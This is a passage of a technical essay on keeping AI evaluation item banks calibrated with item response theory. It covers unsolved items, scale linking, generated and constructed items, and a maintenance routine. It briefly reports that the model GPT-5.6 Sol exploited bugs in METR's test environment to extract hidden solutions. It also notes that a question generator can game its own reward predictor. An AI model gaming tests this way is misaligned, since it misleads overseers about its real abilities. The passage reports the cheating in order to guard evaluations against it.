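Epoch now has a much harder set, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It contains 68 open problems that a model must prove or disprove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Across the two sets, Astra's success probability is near 1 on many items and near 0 on many others, but probably in between on only a few, so a calibration probe would still need problems for the middle strata.

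Long tasks for testing agents are also in short supply. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes 50% of the time. In IRT terms, it is the task length at which difficulty equals the model's ability. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. Only five of the 228 tasks in a later suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

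*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On the scale that Liu and colleagues fitted to METR's tasks, one doubling is about 0.7 to 0.85 units of difficulty, so a rise of 1.5 units would take about seven months at that rate.

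A probe needs tasks much longer than the model's horizon. With a discrimination of 1, an item with p = 0.1 must have a difficulty 2.2 units above the model's ability, which on the same scale means a task roughly six times as long as the horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, that is about 240 hours, or six working weeks. Detecting a 10-point gap in that stratum takes 71 tasks, and timing one person on each would take about 17,000 hours. Early in 2026, a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the evaluation team might struggle to create suitable new software tasks through the end of the year.

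### Items that no model has solved

The hardest items in a bank have the least reliable difficulties. An item that every model has failed has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty.

A prior gives a finite answer, but the answer then depends heavily on the prior. In a Rasch model with known abilities and a normal prior on difficulty (mean 0, standard deviation σ), the most probable difficulty of an unsolved item solves

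b = σ² Σ pₘ

where pₘ is model m's success probability at that difficulty. Suppose 20 models with an ability of 0 have all failed the item, and the tester wants to use it on a new model with an ability of 2.5.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated difficulty | New model's predicted p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3.83 | 0.21 |

From the same 20 failures, the new model's predicted chance of success could be anywhere from 21% to 59%, depending only on the prior. If the bank has 50 such items and the same models attempted each one, all 50 items get the same estimate, although some may be far harder than others. Hernández-Orallo (2026) makes the general objection in *Artificiality's First Exam* that IRT can't anticipate the difficulty of an item nobody has solved yet.

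METR had a similar problem with modelling choices when it found a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that restrains extreme estimates much as a prior does. METR (2026) reports that correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less, and that results become more sensitive to such choices as the suite saturates.

Repeated attempts can set a lower limit on an item's difficulty. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath to see how many problems it would ever solve. If a model fails all 32 independent attempts at an item, its chance of success is below 9% with 95% confidence. If the item's discrimination is 1, its difficulty is then at least 2.3 logits above the model's ability. This limit applies only to that model, and the item could be much harder.

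An unsolved item may also be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found issues with two problems that had affected earlier scores. In one case the grader was faulty, and several models had in fact solved the problem. Epoch could correct those scores because it had the models' solutions.

A first success also needs checking. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. On Liu and colleagues' scale, that range covers almost four units of difficulty, nearly as much as the whole five-item ladder. Counting such successes as real will make the hardest items look far too easy.

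### Replacing items without losing the scale

When testers replace old items, they have to put the new ones on the same scale, or a change in the items can look like a change in the models. For example, when METR (2026) expanded its suite from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

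*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that had results on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope from old horizons to new ones was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the slope were 1, multiplying every old horizon by the same factor would give the new ones. With a slope of 1.206, if one model's old horizon was eight times another's, its new horizon would be about 12 times the other's.

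Seven models are too few to estimate this slope precisely. Costa calculates that this comparison could reliably detect a difference from 1 only if it were about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 shared models, or 23 in a similar comparison between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. He recommends planning the overlap in advance, with shared models or items from across the old range of scores and from several model families. For an item bank, this means keeping some anchors in every stratum, including a few that are easy for the newest models.

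Anchors can become easier or harder over time, which psychometricians call item parameter drift. An item may become easier because a model has trained on it, or because developers have improved their models specifically on that type of task. An agent task can become harder if an update breaks software it depends on. The tester should therefore compare new results with predictions from the old parameters. Suppose a new model's predicted chance of passing is near 0.5 on each of 60 old items. If it passes 42 instead of the expected 30, the excess is about three standard deviations. This calculation treats the model's ability as known, so the tester has to estimate that ability from other items that are unlikely to have drifted.

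Private items help distinguish a leak from a general improvement. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the first version of Tier 4, and Epoch held out the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. A leak should have made the accessible problems easier, so this result shows no sign of one. But with sets this small, a test would need a true difference of about 40 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

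### Linking whole benchmarks with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index links results across several generations of benchmarks. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses existing scores to put models and benchmarks on one scale, even when no single benchmark covers all the models.

Overlapping results let evaluators compare models that took different benchmarks. In a simplified example, model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, so the new benchmark is 3.6 units harder on the logit scale. Model B has taken only the new benchmark and scores 60%, which puts it 1.8 units above A. If both benchmarks have the same slope, B should score about 98% on the old one, so evaluators can compare B with models from the old benchmark's period without running B on that benchmark.

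The resulting capability estimates rise roughly in a straight line over time, although the method uses no dates. A tester could use a new model's position on such an index to choose which item difficulties to try first. However, a benchmark's average difficulty doesn't identify the items that a model will pass 10% of the time, and a general index can hide a weakness in the domain that the probe covers, so the tester still has to estimate θ from items in that domain.

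### Generating questions at a target difficulty

Truong and colleagues tried to fill gaps in a bank by training a language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on existing questions, each labelled with its predicted difficulty. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = −|b̂ − b_target|

where b̂ is the difficulty that their text-based predictor gives the new question. To produce one question, the generator writes 64 candidates and the software keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target.

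On test inputs, the average difference between target and predicted difficulty was 0.15, just over a tenth of the difference with fine-tuning alone. But this figure doesn't show how close the questions are to the target difficulty when models answer them. The same predictor supplies the reward, picks the winning candidate and measures the result, so the generator can succeed by exploiting the predictor's mistakes. The risk is greatest for very hard questions, because the predictor has few solved examples at that level to learn from.

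To check generated questions against real responses, the team also produced two sets of 1,000 questions for the safety benchmark AIR-Bench and ran 35 models on them and on the original questions. For eight models left out of the item fitting, abilities measured with the original questions and with the generated ones had a correlation of about 0.81. This suggests that the generated questions measured much the same ability, but the correlation doesn't show that each question had the requested difficulty.

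Truong and colleagues recommend that people review generated questions for bias and accuracy. This review is harder when the questions are meant to exceed current models' abilities, because the generator may not know the right answer. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models tried to design whole new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation is harder than writing another question in a known format, but the result is a reason for caution. The tester should put generated items in a trial batch and add them to the bank only after several models have attempted them.

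### Setting difficulty by construction

Another approach is to start with the solution and build a problem whose difficulty follows from it. LifeEval does this by changing the margin around a predicted age at death. Hernández-Orallo does it with sequences in a test called C-test ONE, where the model has to continue a list such as Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The rule for this list is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy".

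The test measures difficulty in bits, using a version of Levin complexity:

Kt = min [c(d) + log₂ τ(d)]

Here d is a description of the rule that produces the right continuation, and the minimum is over all such descriptions. The term c(d) is −log₂ of the probability that a reference language model gives the description after seeing the start of the sequence, and τ(d) is the number of tokens the model uses to carry out the rule. For a description with a probability of about one in a million, c(d) is about 20 bits. If carrying out the rule takes about 1,000 tokens, that adds about 10 bits, for a total of about 30, and each extra bit doubles the search effort.

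Some sequences have several reasonable continuations. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. The test excludes an item if two about equally simple rules give different answers. Showing more of the sequence usually eliminates the competing rules.

A reference model with 14 billion parameters was enough to measure the difficulty of items for much stronger models. Across 12 models, the rank correlation between difficulty in bits and performance was −0.79. The models' abilities on the test correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hernández-Orallo estimates that the test can produce certified items up to about 190 bits beyond the strongest of the 12 models.

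This addresses the problem of ordering unsolved items, but finding the shortest description is generally intractable. The search may miss a simpler solution, so the calculated difficulty is only an upper bound. The tester also has to fit the relation between bits and logits before using the items to target particular success probabilities, and that relation is an extrapolation beyond the hardest solved items. Good calibration on sequences would also be weak evidence that a model is well calibrated when repairing software.

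For ordinary tasks, a tester can make hard items by combining easier ones. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of three unrelated questions correctly, its chance of getting all three right is 12.5%. This method takes little work, but the questions must be independent given the model's ability. The combined items also partly test whether the model can combine probabilities, which is different from recognising that a single task is hard.

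### Estimating ability from solved transcripts

Models that pass every item may still solve the items differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of correct solutions can reveal a model's ability on harder work. It covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and used models from earlier half-year periods to predict the abilities of models from the next period.

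The researchers fitted a two-parameter IRT model with a fixed guessing floor to all the results in each domain. For each period, they called an item saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved it. They measured each new model's true ability on the unsaturated items, with the item parameters held fixed. They withheld those results from the prediction methods, which used only correct transcripts from up to 100 saturated items, chosen from across the range of difficulty.

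The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model read two correct solutions to the same item and decided which came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models of known ability showed how these judgments related to differences in ability. Comparisons with a new model then gave an estimate of its ability.

| | All domains | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
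|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, baseline | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Mean squared error, pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

An overall squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. The baseline was weak because it assumed no progress, assigning every new model the average ability of the previous period's models. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a stronger baseline. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and in cybersecurity, but not in science or in mathematics.

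Pairwise judging predicted surprisingly well for models stronger than any reference model. Its error didn't clearly increase as the gap in ability grew, while the other methods' error did. On coding, it also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with every model's reasoning hidden.

Pairwise judging failed when the type of model changed. In mathematics, judges using reference models from late 2024 underestimated the ability of the first open reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With an error of 2.5 units and a discrimination of 1, an item chosen for a 10% chance of success would actually have a 57% chance. Removing the reasoning text reduced the squared error by only about half. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four out of ten historical periods tested in mathematics and science.

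Transcripts can suggest how hard the next items in a calibration probe should be. They can't replace those items, because a model's confidence on tasks it solves is weak evidence of its confidence on tasks it would fail.

### A maintenance routine

The item bank should be updated when measurements show a need, rather than on a fixed schedule, because the rate of progress can change. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A yearly review that was adequate in 2024 could now leave a probe without hard items for months.

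A new version of a familiar model also needs its own ability estimate. Truong and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench and found abilities ranging from −0.63 to 0.99. This 1.6-logit range is slightly larger than the gap between the first two models in the opening example.

The thresholds below are rules of thumb for a probe meant to detect a 10-point gap in its outer strata.

| What to measure | Trigger | What to do |
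|---|---|---|
| Model version, scaffold and tools | Any change | Estimate θ again from 20 to 30 items and recalculate p for the bank |
| Unused items in each stratum | Fewer than 71 at p = 0.1 or 0.9 | Write, generate or construct items at the missing difficulty |
| Predicted p for the weakest model still under test | Above 0.97 | Retire the item from probes, but keep it if it is a useful anchor |
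| Observed success rate in each stratum | More than two standard errors from the prediction | Check θ if all strata shift the same way; otherwise refit the items |
| Anchor difficulty in the old and new fits | Difference of more than three standard errors | Stop using the item as an anchor and look for a leak or broken environment |
| Results on public and private items, after allowing for difficulty | Significantly better results on public items | Move the probe to private or newly written items |
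| Items that every model has failed | First recorded success | Check the transcript for cheating, then refit the difficulty |
| Success rate of the strongest model on the hardest items | Above 50% | Commission harder items before the next model arrives |

The tester should save full outputs as well as scores, so that they can regrade the outputs after correcting the grader. Batzner and colleagues designed their shared results repository for this kind of audit. It can store the output for each item, leaves accepted records unchanged, and handles errors with explicit corrections or retractions. An item bank can keep a similar record by giving every edited item a new version number and keeping its old parameters. Results from before and after the edit then stay separate in the next fit.

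If no suitable items exist for the hardest stratum, the tester should leave it empty and report the range of success probabilities that the probe covered. Filling it with the hardest items available would make the stratum easier than its label, and an unchanged model could then look newly overconfident when a later probe uses items that are hard enough.
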